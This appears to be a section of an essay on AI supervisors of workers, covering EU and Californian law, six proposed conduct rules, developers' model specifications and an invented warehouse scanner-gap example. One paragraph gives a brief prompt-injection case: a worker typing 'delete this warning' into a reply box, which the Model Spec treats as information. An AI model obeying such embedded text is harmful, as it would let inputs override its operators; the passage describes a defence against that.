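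Other Californian laws limit what employers can demand or watch. Since 2022, warehouses have had to tell workers their quotas, and may not enforce a quota that stops workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that the bills Newsom signed in autumn 2026 include bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions.

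| Law | Whom it protects | What people must do | What the worker can get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers in the EU | Take every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | Written reasons, a contact person, a reply to a review request within two weeks | National laws were due on 2 December |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a serious, fully automated decision | Intervene if the person asks | A chance to give her side and contest the decision | In force |
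| AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI at work | Oversee the system | An explanation of the AI's role | Emotion ban in force; postponement proposed for high-risk duties |
| Convention No. 193 | Platform workers in countries that ratify | Have "appropriate" involvement | A written explanation and, for some decisions, a review | Adopted; needs two ratifications |
| California's SB 947 | Employees in California | Corroborate the software's output | A notice, a human contact, a description of her own data | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

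An employer that wants a single policy could extend the directive's rights to all its staff and add a hearing before any penalty. This would take managers' time, but the employer would no longer have to work out whether each program counts as AI or whether each decision is fully automated.

### Six rules for the system's conduct

These laws contain little about how an AI supervisor should talk to workers. Six rules would cover most of the failures that workers have reported or researchers have found in experiments. The evidence is stronger for some rules than for others, and nobody has tested all six together.

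1. Say that it is software. The experiments on AI labels suggest that this makes messages less effective, so the case for the rule is honesty. Workers also need to know whether a person has looked at their case before they can decide how to respond. The AI Act requires developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.
2. Give reasons tied to the case. Greenberg's pay-cut study supports full explanations from human bosses. Experiments with general explanations from software had mixed results, and reasons for an individual result remain untested. The system should give only reasons that it can trace to the actual calculation, and otherwise admit that it has none.
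3. Ask before accusing. The accounts of Amazon's pickers and the Amsterdam ruling both support this rule, while the survey of Uber drivers supports it only for some decisions. No experiment has compared an AI that asks first with one that accuses first.
4. Never feign concern. Firms will find this hard, given how well the scripted persona "Emily" worked on rejected applicants, although claims of shared feeling lose value once people know that an AI wrote them. "The log does not show what you were doing" is true and considerate. "I know how stressful this must be" claims an insight the system may not have and, on a platform, may rest on an inference about emotions that EU law forbids.
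5. Name a person who can overrule it. The complaints about Uber's powerless support agents suggest that a contact without authority is not enough. The directive requires a contact person with suitable authority. How much this improves felt respect, or the number of mistakes a firm corrects, is untested.
6. Protect those who complain. The system should not use a complaint as an input to any score or shift allocation, or count the time a worker spends making it as idle. Otherwise a picker who stops to explain one gap creates another. The effect on complaints is untested with AI supervisors, although the directive and California's act both forbid retaliation.

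The first four rules come from the conduct view. Naming a person who can overrule the system meets the demand that somebody be accountable, and protecting complainants gives workers a little power. The rules can conflict. Asking before accusing delays a decision, which is a problem if the supervisor suspects that a driver is drunk. The platform could immediately suspend her with pay, tell her that it has not reached a conclusion, and have a person call her the same day.

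### What developers promise

Employers can build a conversational supervisor on a general-purpose model, whose developer has already decided a good deal about how it treats people. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Neither document is mainly about supervision at work, so what a worker can expect depends partly on how she comes into contact with the model.

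Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes between Anthropic, the "operators" that build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. An employer that sets up Claude as a supervisor is an operator. A worker who types questions to it would normally be a user, so she would have some protections that her employer cannot remove. Claude should not deny being an AI if she sincerely asks, deceive her in ways that damage her interests, or obey an instruction to demean her. It should also tell her what it cannot help with, so she can look for help elsewhere.

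If the same model reads a picker's scanner log and drafts a warning for her manager to give her, she is neither its user nor its customer. The constitution still says Claude should care about the wellbeing of people in her position and be honest and considerate towards them. It gives the example of a negotiation, where Claude should treat the other side decently but not represent its interests. That standard is reasonable between two companies with their own lawyers, but a picker may have nobody to represent her, and being owed consideration does not entitle her to a reason for the warning or a hearing.

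OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises often, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer that builds the product, then the user's. Text that reaches the model in documents or through other software has no authority by default, and the model treats it as information. This would include a picker's written explanation forwarded by a warehouse program. Without this rule, anyone could cancel a warning by writing "delete this warning" in the reply box. Under the Spec, the model should also be honest and must not help with some serious harms, whoever the victim is. But the Spec gives people no way to instruct the model if it only assesses them.

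These documents guide how the companies train and test models. They are not contracts with workers, so a picker whom Claude treated inconsiderately could complain to Anthropic but probably could not enforce the constitution in court.

Developers could close most of the gap by extending the protections for users to anyone a model directs, evaluates or disciplines, even if that person never messages it. A model drafting a warning would then refuse to invent a reason, state what the record cannot show, and recommend asking the worker before issuing it. Developers could test this with cases in which the employer instructs the model to hide the real reason, and publish how often it complies.

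Defenders of the power view fairly object that this would let a software company decide what workers are owed. Workers did not elect Anthropic or OpenAI any more than they elected their employer, and either company could weaken its rules to keep a large customer. Developers' rules are therefore better as a minimum beneath labour law and collective agreements than as a replacement for them.

### A 38-minute gap

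The following example is invented. A picker's scanner records nothing between 10:12 and 10:50. A team leader had noticed a damaged shelf and asked her to keep people away from it until a technician arrived. Nobody entered this in the system. At 11:00 the software sends her a message:

> Time off task: 38 min. You have failed to meet productivity standards. This is a written warning. Further violations may lead to termination.

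A system that followed the six rules could write this instead:

> This is an automated message that no person has reviewed yet. Your scanner recorded no scans from 10:12 to 10:50 today. The software flags every gap of more than 15 minutes outside breaks. The record does not show what you were doing, and many gaps have a good explanation, such as a fault, a safety problem or helping a colleague. What happened? You can answer here or talk to Maria Keller, the shift manager, by the end of Friday's shift. You do not need to give medical details. She can clear the gap, and nobody will issue a warning before she has considered your answer. Time spent answering counts as work. Disagreeing will not affect your score or your shifts.

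The scores below are estimates of how a picker might answer Colquitt's nine questions, from 1 to 5. They are illustrations, not data.

| Question | Curt warning | Better message | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite? | 2 | 5 | The first is brusque |
| Treated you with dignity? | 2 | 4 | The second does not presume guilt |
| Treated you with respect? | 2 | 4 | The second asks for her account |
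| No improper remarks? | 5 | 5 | Neither contains any |
| Candid? | 2 | 5 | The second admits what the record leaves out |
| Explained the procedure thoroughly? | 1 | 4 | The second gives the threshold and the next steps |
| Gave reasonable explanations? | 1 | 4 | The first never explains why the gap matters |
| Timely? | 4 | 5 | Both are quick, but the second comes before any penalty |
| Tailored to you? | 2 | 4 | The second gives her times and asks about her circumstances |

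The curt warning averages 2.75 for interpersonal justice and 2.0 for informational justice, while the better message averages 4.5 and 4.4. A picker who agreed with Susienka that software cannot respect anyone might give the better message only 2 for both dignity and respect, which would lower its interpersonal average to 3.5.

The better message also leads to a better decision, as long as the firm keeps its promises. The picker mentions the shelf, and Maria Keller confirms it with the team leader and clears the gap. The firm learns that its software counts guarding a hazard as idle time. With the curt warning instead, the next picker might walk past the damaged shelf.

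But suppose the warehouse requires 420 picks an hour, and this picker can keep up only 380 without pain in her wrists. Clearing the gap lowers her target for the eight-hour shift from 3,360 items to 3,094. In the remaining 7 hours and 22 minutes she picks about 2,800, almost 300 short. The next day she receives another message, just as courteous, with her correct rate, a question about whether anything slowed her down, and Maria Keller's name. She answers that the required rate hurts her wrists. Maria Keller can excuse a bad day but has no authority to change the rate, so the same message arrives the following week.

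All of these messages could score above 4 while the target stayed the same. If the picker can meet the target only by skipping toilet breaks, California's quota law would help her. But if the only harm is that it wears out her wrists, she would have to rely on general health and safety law, a union or a sympathetic director.

An AI supervisor could at least tell a warehouse picker who set the picking rate, what evidence they used and how workers can challenge it together. Anything beyond that would be up to the employer. It could agree with the pickers' representatives that if more than one in ten pickers misses the rate in an ordinary week, it will stop issuing warnings about speed until somebody independent has reviewed the rate. Managers might object that pickers could slow down on purpose to trigger a review. The reviewer could check for this by comparing the rate with injury records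 and with the pace that experienced pickers keep up over a whole shift. This arrangement is untested, and the warehouse would lose some output if the rate turned out to be too high.
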